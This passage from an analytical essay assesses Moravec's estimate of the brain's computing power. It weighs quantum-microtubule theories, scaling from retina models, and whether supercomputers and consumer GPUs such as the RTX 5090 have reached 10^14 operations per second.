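The theory also faces physical objections. In one version, tubulin switches when an electron hops within the dimer. According to *Tubulin tail solitons*, the electron would have to cross an energy barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, about 15 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature. Barriers this high apparently make the lattice insensitive to electrical conditions in the surrounding fluid, in which case synaptic activity could not easily steer it. Georgiev argues in *Revisiting the microtubule based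 quantum models of mind* that GTP cannot power the switching in stable microtubules, and Hameroff himself describes neuronal microtubules as unusually stable.

Włodzisław Duch, a computational scientist, objected in 1998 that microtubules occur in all eukaryotic cells (those with a nucleus). He asked why minds depend so heavily on brains if microtubules do the computing behind thought. Hameroff's favourite example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims, finds food and, he says, learns without any synapses. Duch attributed its behaviour to ordinary biochemical reactions and wanted experimental proof before anyone applied the idea to people.

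Duch's objection means that finding microtubules in neurons is no evidence that the microtubules compute. It doesn't rule out that they do, because many cells have channels for charged atoms, and neurons have put theirs to special use. The paramecium is weak evidence too, since it shows that one cell can control fairly complicated behaviour but not how many operations that takes.

Damaging microtubules is an equally unclear test of whether they compute. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out in 1995 that patients who take colchicine, a gout drug that breaks microtubules down, remain conscious. Hameroff answered that the drug doesn't reach the brain from the bloodstream, and that it caused profound impairment when researchers injected it into the brains of mice. But neurons also use microtubules to move materials around, so damaging them would impair the brain whether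 or not they compute.

Thagard's more general point, that chemistry affects thinking, is much easier to accept. Hormones change how readily neurons fire, and gases such as nitric oxide spread from one neuron to many others. But these signals are mostly slow. Some synapses act over seconds, and the effects of some signalling molecules last for hours or days. Suppose a program tracked 100 chemical concentrations in each of 10^11 neurons, ten times a second, at ten FLOPs per update. That would take 10^15 FLOP/s, within the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. Tracking the chemistry of every synapse separately would take more computation, but individual proteins would still not need their own processors, because enzymes often amplify a signal by activating hundreds of molecules that all carry the same signal.

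### The Penrose–Hameroff proposal

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in superpositions of zero and one, to solve some problems in far fewer steps than any known method on a conventional computer. In general, a conventional computer simulating *n* qubits has to keep track of 2^*n* numbers, or about 10^15 for 50 qubits. If neurons computed with large numbers of qubits, Moravec's estimate could be far too low.

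Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, goes further and argues that human understanding can't be computation at all. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, yet Penrose argues that people can see that such statements are true. If he is right, no number of instructions per second would be enough to reproduce human understanding. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* cites David Deutsch's 1985 proof that quantum computers can compute only what ordinary ones can. Quantum computing alone therefore wouldn't support Penrose's conclusion, and he also needs new physics.

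He finds it in the way superpositions end. In his theory, an object in two positions at once bends space-time in two slightly different ways. This is unstable, and the object settles into one position after a time

*t* ≈ *ħ* ÷ *E*

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational energy of the separation. A larger mass has a larger *E*, so it settles sooner. Penrose suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable, and that each such event is a moment of conscious experience.

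Hameroff proposed tubulin as the object. Tubulins in many neurons would enter a shared superposition, compute while it lasted, and then settle into definite states that influence whether the neurons fire. Inputs from synapses would tune, or "orchestrate", the process, hence the name orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR). By the formula, an event lasting 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, would need about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. Hameroff assumed that each neuron has 10^9 tubulins and that a thousandth of them take part, so the event would involve about 20,000 neurons.

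### How long a superposition could last

A superposition ends when anything interacts differently with its two versions. Physicists call this decoherence, and they usually cool quantum computers close to absolute zero to slow it down. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long superpositions would survive in a warm, wet brain. A neuron that is both firing and not firing has about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once, and collisions would end this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. A superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. The relevant brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long as either superposition would last.

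For a microtubule disturbed by a nearby ion, Tegmark's formula is

*t* ≈ 4π*ε*₀ *a*³ √(*mkT*) ÷ (*N* *q*² *s*)

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* its mass, *T* the temperature, *N* the number of elementary charges in the superposition, *q* the size of each charge, and *s* the distance between the two superposed positions. The constants *ε*₀ and *k* are the vacuum permittivity and Boltzmann's constant.

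In 2002, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark with *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They agreed with him about neurons but argued that he had modelled the wrong thing in microtubules.

| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | a kink travelling along the microtubule | the shapes of individual tubulins |
| Distance between the two positions | 24 nanometres | about the width of an atomic nucleus |
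| Electrical disturbance acts on | a net charge | a dipole (separated positive and negative charges) |
| Weakening of electric forces by the surroundings | none | tenfold |
| Survival time | 10^-13 seconds | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |

Most of the difference comes from the second row. A nucleus is a few millionths of a nanometre wide, so that change alone makes the time about ten million times longer. It isn't clear that Orch OR can justify the change. Hameroff now describes the two states of a tubulin as opposite electric or magnetic dipoles, with only a tiny shift in the nuclei. If the dipoles are electric, the electrons must differ in position by far more than the width of a nucleus, and nearby ions would presumably respond to that difference.

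Even 10^-4 seconds was too short for a 25-millisecond event. Hagan and colleagues conjectured that a gel of another protein, actin, might keep ions away from bundles of microtubules and extend the time to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds. They also conjectured that the cell's energy supply might maintain the superposition, much as pumping energy into a laser keeps its light coherent.

Their best criticism is that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as temperature rises, contrary to experience. But their own version keeps the same dependence on temperature. They also noted that the derivation assumes decoherence is much faster than the system's other changes, an assumption their longer times violate. These points weaken confidence in both Tegmark's figure of 10^-13 seconds and their replacement for it.

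In 2014 Hameroff suggested instead that the events might be shorter and occur ten million times a second, so that a superposition would need to last only 10^-7 seconds. He cited measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which found that the electrical resistance of single microtubules dropped sharply at certain frequencies at room temperature. Hameroff reads this as quantum coherence lasting 10^-4 seconds, whereas Bandyopadhyay at first called it only "some kind of resonance". But by Penrose's formula, an event 250,000 times shorter needs 250,000 times as many tubulins. On Hameroff's earlier assumptions, that means about five billion neurons in one superposition.

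Later theory has not settled the matter. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) notes that estimates for this proposal span twelve orders of magnitude because the inputs are contested. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) finds that Tegmark's result holds for neurons but may not hold for microtubules if disturbances around them persist much longer than in ordinary water. It does not claim that useful quantum states exist in microtubules. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) defends long survival times and cites algae, which may use quantum effects to move captured light energy over about 2.5 nanometres. That distance is less than a third of the length of one tubulin dimer, and a microtubule with Tuszynski's 1,250 rings is 10,000 nanometres long.

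The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a different carrier, the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms. He estimated that these could stay coherent for about a second in solution, and for more than a day inside a cluster called a Posner molecule. Nuclear spins stay coherent this long because they interact weakly with their surroundings. That also makes it harder to see how a neuron would read or change them.

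### Experiments since 2024

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light they absorbed than separate tubulins did. They attributed this to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light collectively and therefore faster. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) used a computer model and found that the effect grows with the size of an orderly microtubule and that disorder can weaken it.

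The review *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) mentions links between superradiance and faster quantum algorithms. But the 2024 experiment measured how efficiently microtubules emit light, and did not show them storing a signal from a synapse or affecting a spike. Exciting tryptophan also takes more than 150 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature. The experimenters supplied that energy with ultraviolet light, but a neuron would need its own source.

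The work on anaesthesia is closer to brain function. Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by acting on microtubules, though the more common view is that they act on proteins in the cell membrane. In 2024 Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. The rats took about a minute longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a standard sign of unconsciousness in animals. This fits Hameroff's prediction and suggests that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane works. However, the drug could also have acted by changing transport inside the cell, and the experiment did not measure superpositions or information processing. To test Moravec's figure, researchers would have to alter the states of tubulins while leaving the scaffolding and transport intact, and then find that the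 neuron's firing changed.

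## Whether the retina can stand for the rest of the brain

In the 1998 peer commentary, Paul Hughes brought up microtubules and also asked why Moravec treated a neuron as a simple on/off switch. Moravec replied that he had based his calculation on a whole retina rather than on neurons, comparing it with a 1,000-MIPS computer processing a high-definition television picture. If the program's results are as good as the retina's, its instruction count already accounts for whatever happens inside the cells.

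This is a strong answer, and it would also apply to the later studies of dendrites. But like any functional estimate, it assumes that the program does everything useful the tissue does and that the tissue is typical of the rest of the brain. Moravec allowed for an exception to the first assumption in his reply, with the condition "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

The assumption that the retina is typical holds up better against some objections than others. Retinal neurons contain microtubules, as other neurons do, so if microtubules did heavy computing everywhere, the results should show up in the retina's output. But the highest estimates of dendritic computation are based on pyramidal cells in the cortex. Carlsmith notes that the retina does some dendritic computation, but that various results on dendrites concern pyramidal cells, particularly their longest dendrite.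 A cortical neuron might therefore do something that no retinal neuron does, and that even a perfect program for the retina would leave out.

### What the retina does besides detecting edges and motion

Carlsmith draws on *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, a 2010 review by Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister, for several examples of what the retina does beyond detecting edges and motion. The retina largely corrects for the slow response of its light-sensing cells, which would otherwise make its signal trail behind a moving object. It also adjusts its sensitivity to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, although a spiking neuron's signal can vary only about a hundredfold. When the eye jumps and the image smears, circuits in the retina help suppress the useless signal.

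Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, describe other examples. If a moving bar suddenly reverses near a ganglion cell's patch of the image, the cell responds much more strongly after the reversal. Stronger stimuli also produce earlier responses, so the timing of a spike carries information about brightness. And if one flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time they would have responded to it. At 6 to 12 flashes per second, the delay before the burst is proportional to the interval between flashes, so the retina must keep a brief record of the rhythm.

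The missing-flash response shows that Moravec's rate of ten images a second is too low for some of what the retina does. To follow 12 flashes a second, a program needs at least 24 images a second, one for each flash and one for each dark interval. Correcting the rate for this response alone would multiply his estimate for the retina by about 2.4.

Moravec listed five kinds of neuron in the retina, but each comes in several types. According to Carlsmith, humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, and Meister thought the retina as a whole probably has about a hundred cell types. The ganglion cell types share the optic nerve's million or so fibres, about 50,000 each on average, so having 20 types doesn't mean that the retina sends 20 times as many signals as Moravec assumed. But each signal could take more computation, because some types may respond to things that take far more than 100 instructions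 to detect.

Some of the additional abilities probably take little computation. Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three changing quantities can capture the chemistry of light adaptation. Updating three quantities for each of a million image points, ten times a second, at ten instructions per update, would take 300 million instructions per second, which is less than a third of Moravec's billion. However, Gollisch and Meister thought that the variety of cells in the retina pointed to many undiscovered functions, and nobody can estimate how much computation those would take.

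A retinal implant would directly test whether a program does everything the retina does. Engineers could feed the program's output into the optic nerve and find out how well the patient sees. Implants exist, but the Stanford Artificial Retina Project, which Carlsmith quotes, considers them so limited that no blind patient would give up a cane or guide dog for one. Meister blames the connection between the device and the nerve fibres rather than computation. The implants' poor performance is therefore no evidence against Moravec's figure, but it prevents the best test of that figure.

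### What it costs to predict the retina's output

Researchers have instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings of ganglion cells to predict how the cells respond to films. This method does not require a list of the retina's functions, so in principle it will not miss a function that nobody has thought of, as long as the films trigger it.

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, which is close to the limit, since Carlsmith puts the retina's own reliability at 0.8. The researchers trained it only on natural scenes, but according to Tanaka and colleagues it also reproduced the retina's responses to eight classes of artificial stimuli, including those to a missing flash and a reversing bar, and the retina's correction for motion.

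The network takes in 50 by 50 image points over the previous 40 time steps. Each layer slides eight filters over its input, except the last, which combines the results into a prediction for each ganglion cell. From the layer sizes that Tanaka and colleagues give, one time step requires:

- in the first layer, 8 filters × 36 × 36 positions × 9,000 weights = 93 million multiply-adds
- in the second layer, 8 filters × 26 × 26 positions × 968 weights = 5 million multiply-adds

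The last layer adds very little if the network predicts only one ganglion cell. At two FLOPs per multiply-add and 100 time steps per second, the total is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which matches the figure that Stephen Baccus, one of the network's creators, gave Carlsmith.

Predicting the output of one ganglion cell therefore takes 20 times as much computing as Moravec allowed for the entire retina. But many cells can share the first two layers, and each extra cell adds only about a million FLOP/s in the last layer. Experimenters usually record from 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. If the same network served 2,500 cells, one for each image point, it would need only about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith used this lower figure, though he admitted that he had no clear way to choose the number of cells. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

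Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, so the network needs about 10,000 times as much. It makes 100 predictions a second, while Moravec assumed ten time steps, which accounts for a factor of ten. The rest of the difference is because each prediction takes about 90,000 FLOPs, compared with Moravec's 100 instructions per step.

Eleanor Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a different kind of network, a recurrent one, on recordings from primates, whose retinas are more like ours. A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier input from one time step to the next. Theirs captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variation. By Carlsmith's estimate, it needs about 10^5 FLOPs for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how many ganglion cells one copy could serve, so he assumed one, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.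 If one copy could serve several neighbouring cells, each cell would require less computation.

Carlsmith scaled both results up to the brain by several measures, including mass, neurons and synapses. The salamander network gave 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s and the primate network 10^17 to 10^20. Even the lowest estimate is a hundred times Moravec's total. Carlsmith treats these estimates as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s he finds plausible. He doesn't know what running such networks for a whole retina would involve, and he is wary of relying on a few studies that he hasn't examined in depth. He also suspects that the networks use more computation, possibly much more, than the retina's job requires.

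The design of the salamander network gives good grounds for that suspicion. Each first-layer filter combines 15 × 15 image points over 40 time steps, and the network repeats the whole calculation at every step, although 39 of the 40 images are the same as before. If a program could apply each filter first across space and then across time without losing accuracy, it would need 225 + 40 = 265 multiply-adds at each position instead of 9,000. The first two layers would then need about a twelfth as much computation. Predicting spikes is also harder than supplying the brain with useful signals. E. J. Chichilnisky, who also advised Carlsmith, said that when a model of the retina is slightly wrong, it's hard to know whether the error matters.

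Tanaka and colleagues found that much smaller models can explain particular responses. To explain the response to the missing flash, they needed only three of the network's eight kinds of first-layer unit. The whole screen flashes at once, so a program doesn't have to compare different places. Three filters that each cover 40 time steps need only 120 multiply-adds, plus a few more to combine the results, which is close to Moravec's 100 instructions. But the reduced model works only for uniform flashes, and the researchers derived it from the full network. Their finding that the same set of first-layer units contributes to all four responses they analysed is more useful for a general estimate, because it means that the computation needed to imitate the retina need not rise in proportion to the number of things the retina does.

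The networks also have gaps that could make their computing figures too low. They were trained on small black-and-white films with a narrow range of scenes, and they don't adapt to changes in lighting. They predict each cell separately, but the brain may also use the correlations between cells. A good model of the human retina would need to cover all this, and how much computation it would take is hard to guess. Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina lies between Moravec's and those of the networks. He allowed one multiplication for each of about a billion synapses, 12 times a second, which comes to 1.2 × 10^10 per second. Carlsmith found little justification for this in the passage he cites, and the figure doesn't show that a program of that speed could do the retina's job.

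### Neurons or volume

Anders Sandberg doubted that one could scale up from the retina at all. He described it as a highly optimised, fairly uniform structure that has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might compute considerably more. Because the tissues are so different, he thought Moravec should have compared their neurons rather than their volumes.

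Sandberg's arithmetic, however, was wrong. He gave the brain 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's 10^8 MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives only 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, so if neuron count is the right measure, Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg's separate estimate from groups of cortical neurons was higher than Moravec's, but it was not based on the retina.

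Moravec didn't mention the slip in his reply. He agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would have used another part of the brain if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. But he thought volume was a far better guide than neuron count. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials. Natural selection should therefore favour as much useful computation as possible per unit of volume, however many cells the tissue is divided into. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

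The argument makes sense, but it is about the resources the brain uses, and volume is only one of them. One could equally well scale by energy. In Carlsmith's comparison the brain uses only about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, which would give a total of 4 × 10^12. That is probably too low, because the retina uses a lot of energy to detect light. Sarpeshkar estimated that the light-sensing rods use about 2 milliwatts in the dark. If the brain uses 20 watts, a ratio of 4,000 means that the whole retina uses 5 milliwatts, so the rods would account for about 40 per cent of the retina's energy use.

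Moravec also chose volume because a larger neuron has room for more synapses, but synapses could be counted directly. If the retina has a billion, as Sarpeshkar says, then the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 are 100,000 to a million times as many. This is the best support for Moravec's scaling factor, though Carlsmith couldn't tell where the figure of a billion came from. In Moravec's own example, however, a large neuron has four times as many synapses as 50 small ones combined but does only the same amount of work. If that is right, scaling by synapses would exaggerate the brain's computing power.

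### How large the retina is

Even if volume is the right measure, the factor of 100,000 is probably too high. Moravec's own dimensions gave smaller ratios, and they changed between versions. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but *Rise of the Robots*, written a year later, described it as two centimetres across. His weight of 0.02 grams covers only the retina's image-processing circuitry.

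Leaving out the light-sensing cells is reasonable, because the camera does their job and the program only processes the picture. Moravec's figure for the retina's area is a bigger problem. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its entire surface is about 1,800 square millimetres. If the retina lines two-thirds of that, its area is about 1,200 square millimetres, roughly four times that of Moravec's two-centimetre disc. Sarpeshkar's figure of 2,500 square millimetres, which Carlsmith reports, can't be right for one eye either, because it is larger than the eyeball's whole surface.

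| Basis | Area (cm²) | Thickness (mm) | Volume (cm³) | Brain ÷ retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Brains, Eyes and Computers* | up to 1 | 0.5 | up to 0.05 | at least 30,000 |
| Moravec, *Rise of the Robots*, whole retina | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 9,500 |
| The same, processing circuitry only | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 48,000 |
| Sarpeshkar | 25 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 3,750 |
| Two-thirds of the eyeball's surface | 12 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 7,800 |
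| The same, processing circuitry only | 12 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 12,500 |

With a realistic area, scaling by volume gives a factor of about 10,000 and a total of about 10^13 instructions per second, the figure Moravec published in 1988.

Leaving out the light-sensing cells also brings the estimates based on volume and neuron count closer together, to within a factor of perhaps three instead of a hundred. If the volume excludes these cells, the neuron count should too. They make up most of the retina's 100 million neurons, and Carlsmith puts the remainder at tens of millions. The brain has a few thousand to 10,000 times as many neurons as that remainder. A count like this might explain the factor of 10,000 that Moravec used in 1988 and later remembered as scaling by neurons, though this is a guess.

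### Whether other tissue works harder

None of these measures shows that a cubic millimetre of cortex, or a cortical neuron, does the same amount of computing as its counterpart in the retina. Moravec saw that his estimate could be wrong in either direction. It would be too high if evolution packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, as it may have done because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

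Several of the specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Meister did not think the retina was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, and pointed out that it probably uses almost every known chemical messenger. Baccus was more concerned about the connections, because signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction, from the light-sensing cells to the optic nerve, while the cortex has more connections per neuron and many loops.

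Carlsmith thought the most important difference might be that the retina changes less with experience. Chichilnisky agreed that the brain is probably much more changeable, but expected this to be a difference of degree. The difference does affect how much memory a program needs. The salamander network can use the same eight filters everywhere in the image, so its first layer has only 72,000 weights for more than 10,000 units. In tissue that stores memories, each unit might need its own weights, which would total over 90 million in a network of the same size. Storing these separate weights would not add arithmetic, because the network already performs every multiplication separately at each position. Only changing the weights would add arithmetic, and Carlsmith's estimates of that amount are mostly small compared with the uncertainty about what the retina itself requires.

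### How the total depends on the assumptions

The table below multiplies several estimates for the retina by three scaling factors. Three rows use 300 instructions per detection, in line with Moravec's later figure of "a few hundred". The rows with ten tasks are only illustrations, and assume that the program does ten different things for each optic nerve fibre and shares no work among them.

| What the program does for each of a million fibres | Retina, operations per second | × 1,000 (all neurons) | × 10,000 (realistic volume) | × 100,000 (Moravec's volume) |
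|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detection, 100 instructions, 10 times a second | 10^9 | 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| One detection, 300 instructions, 10 times a second | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Ten tasks, 300 instructions each, 10 times a second | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Ten tasks, 300 instructions each, 100 times a second | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 |
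| Predicts spikes with the salamander network | 10^13 | 10^16 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Predicts spikes with the primate network | 10^14 | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10^19 |

The estimates for the retina differ by a factor of 100,000 and the scaling factors by only 100, so better programs for the retina would narrow the range more than better anatomical measurements would. The estimates in the last two rows are also the easiest to reduce, because nobody designed those networks to save computation.

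Moravec's total of 10^14 instructions per second could be right even if both of his inputs were wrong. He very probably underestimated what the retina does, and if volume is the right measure, he overestimated the scaling factor by a factor of about ten. With the more realistic scaling factor of 10,000, a total of 10^14 requires 10^10 instructions per second for the retina. That is enough for ten tasks at 100 instructions each, or for one detection at 400 instructions made 25 times a second, just fast enough to follow the flashes that salamanders' ganglion cells can track.

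## Whether computer hardware has reached Moravec's figure

Moravec predicted when computers would reach 10^14 instructions per second and roughly what they would cost. Enough time has passed to compare his dates with real machines, whether or not that speed would be enough to match a brain.

### The forecasts and the curve behind them

In 1998 Moravec rated the largest supercomputers at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain. He predicted that their successors "a decade hence will be more than powerful enough". He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars would be wasted on work any person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, with "brains" costing about $1,000. He expected suitable computers in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS "in home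 computers before 2030".

In 2004 Moravec described the goal as a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. He recalled that in the 1980s he had forecast 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. He had since raised the speed tenfold and cut the price tenfold but kept almost the same date, because computing had become cheaper more quickly during the 1990s.

Moravec based the dates on a graph of the MIPS that $1,000 would buy, starting with mechanical calculators in 1900. Computing per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two. By his account, the doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Based on the graph, he thought it might fall further.

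Moravec's forecast for 2030 required computing power per dollar to double only every 18 months. He wrote that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and getting from there to 100 million MIPS in 40 years takes between 26 and 27 doublings. If speeds had kept doubling yearly from the 500 MIPS that he said AI programs had in 1998, they would have reached his figure around 2016, about 14 years earlier than he forecast. In the caption to his graph, he was more cautious and wrote only that human-like robots would be possible before the middle of the century.

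Many engineers predicted in the mid-1970s, and again in 1996, that hardware progress would stop. One of their worries in 1996 was that electrons would soon leak through transistors by quantum tunnelling. Moravec replied that laboratories had already had solutions to the problems of the 1970s. For the newer problems, he put his hopes in single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which switch by the interference of electron waves and work better as they shrink. At about 0.01 micrometres, they would work at room temperature, with over a thousand times the density of existing circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed. He thought chips would probably begin to include them within about ten years.

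### What happened to the pace

Mainstream processors still use conventional transistors rather than quantum-interference devices. Manufacturers have kept shrinking and redesigning these transistors, but one of the main benefits of shrinking them largely disappeared in the mid-2000s. For decades before that, a smaller transistor switched faster and used less power, so each generation of chips could run at a higher clock speed without overheating. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles per second), while the fastest consumer graphics card of 2026 runs at about 2.4 gigahertz.

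Manufacturers made most further gains by putting more processors on each chip. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images for games, took this furthest because they apply the same calculation to many pixels at once. Moravec had foreseen chips with several processors, but not how much performance would depend on whether a program could divide its work among thousands of them.

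Speed per dollar kept improving, but its doubling time became longer instead of shorter. The research institute Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs AI researchers typically used. Over twenty years, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies speed per dollar by 256, whereas doubling every year multiplies it by about a million.

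The AI boom has sped up progress again, though not to the pace of the late 1990s. A later analysis by Epoch AI covers AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, mostly to large companies. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a switch to lower precision doesn't automatically count as progress. Performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then much faster as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

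Rising prices partly explain why price-performance has improved more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 32-bit speed doubled every 1.67 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, the same as in Epoch AI's older data.

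### Supercomputers

Moravec's forecast for supercomputers came true on time. Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful computers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. According to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos reached 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about ten times Moravec's figure for the brain. It cost $100 million and, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy’s ‘Roadrunner’ breaks petaflop* (2008), had 98 terabytes of memory, close to the 100 terabytes that Moravec thought a brain needed.

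Roadrunner got nearly all its speed from special arithmetic chips. Its ordinary processors had a combined peak of only about 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than half of Moravec's figure. But TOP500's *November 2008* (2008) includes a second machine above 10^15 FLOP/s, Jaguar at Oak Ridge, which used only ordinary processors.

The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list at the end of 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its Linpack speed as 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 22,000 times Moravec's figure. Four other machines reach at least 10^18 FLOP/s. Supercomputer speeds grew about a thousandfold in the decade after his forecast, close to one doubling a year. Growth was slower from Roadrunner to LineShine, at about 2,100-fold in 18 years, or one doubling every 1.6 years.

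### A graphics card at home

The nearest thing to a test of the home-computer forecast is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the fastest consumer graphics card. Its speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers. The following ratings, from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, assume that the card performs every operation in full:

| Bits per number | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 |
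|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1/60 |
| 32 | 1.05 × 10^14 | about equal |
| 16 | 2.1 to 4.2 × 10^14 | 2 to 4 times |
| 8 | 4.2 to 8.4 × 10^14 | 4 to 8 times |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17 times |

The 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are given as ranges because they depend on how precisely the card adds up its results. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second, twice the 4-bit speed in the table. That rating counts operations the card can skip when at least two of every four numbers are zero, a pattern found only in specially prepared programs.

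Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, so the RTX 5090's lower-precision ratings aren't comparable with Roadrunner's score. At 64 bits the card is about 600 times slower than Roadrunner. But brains probably don't need such precision, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits to compare old and new chips consistently. At 32 bits, the RTX 5090 reached Moravec's figure when it came out in January 2025, five years before his deadline. Its 2022 predecessor, the RTX 4090, came close, with 82.6 trillion operations per second according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*.

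Moravec's price forecast was less clearly right. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 in 2026. The card's official price was $1,999, which matches his forecast almost exactly but doesn't include the rest of the computer. Few people can buy one at that price. By mid-November 2026 the cheapest at a large US retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* reported that a complete Dell computer with the card cost $7,499.99. That is about $3,700 in 1998 money, nearly four times Moravec's target.

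The next model down, the RTX 5080, sold for about $2,000 in late October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* lists it with 10,752 processing cores, about half as many as the RTX 5090, so it should reach roughly half of Moravec's figure at 32 bits and match it at 16 bits. His estimate was never accurate to within a factor of two, so the $1,000 "brain" has more or less arrived in terms of arithmetic.

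It has also become less affordable since early 2025, whereas Moravec observed that the cost of computing had fallen persistently for a century. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen by 35 per cent in three months. By 30 November, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reported that German prices started at €7,176 and were falling. Tom's Hardware expects no successor to the RTX 5090 before 2028, and the last change of generation raised 32-bit speed by only 27 per cent. Whether a complete $2,000 computer can reach 10^14 32-bit operations per second by 2030 therefore depends mostly on prices falling.

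### Arithmetic and instructions

The comparison so far counts one floating-point operation as one instruction. But Moravec rated computers by how quickly they ran typical programs, and a home computer does much worse on that measure.

The RTX 5090's 32-bit rating comes from a simple multiplication:

21,760 cores × 2 operations per cycle × 2.41 billion cycles per second ≈ 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second

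The two operations are a multiplication and an addition, which each core performs as one instruction. The cores work in groups of 32, and all the cores in a group follow the same instruction with different numbers. The card has 680 groups, so it carries out at most about 680 different instructions per cycle, or 1.6 × 10^12 per second. If each group's shared instruction counts once, the card has 1.6 million MIPS, a sixtieth of Moravec's figure.

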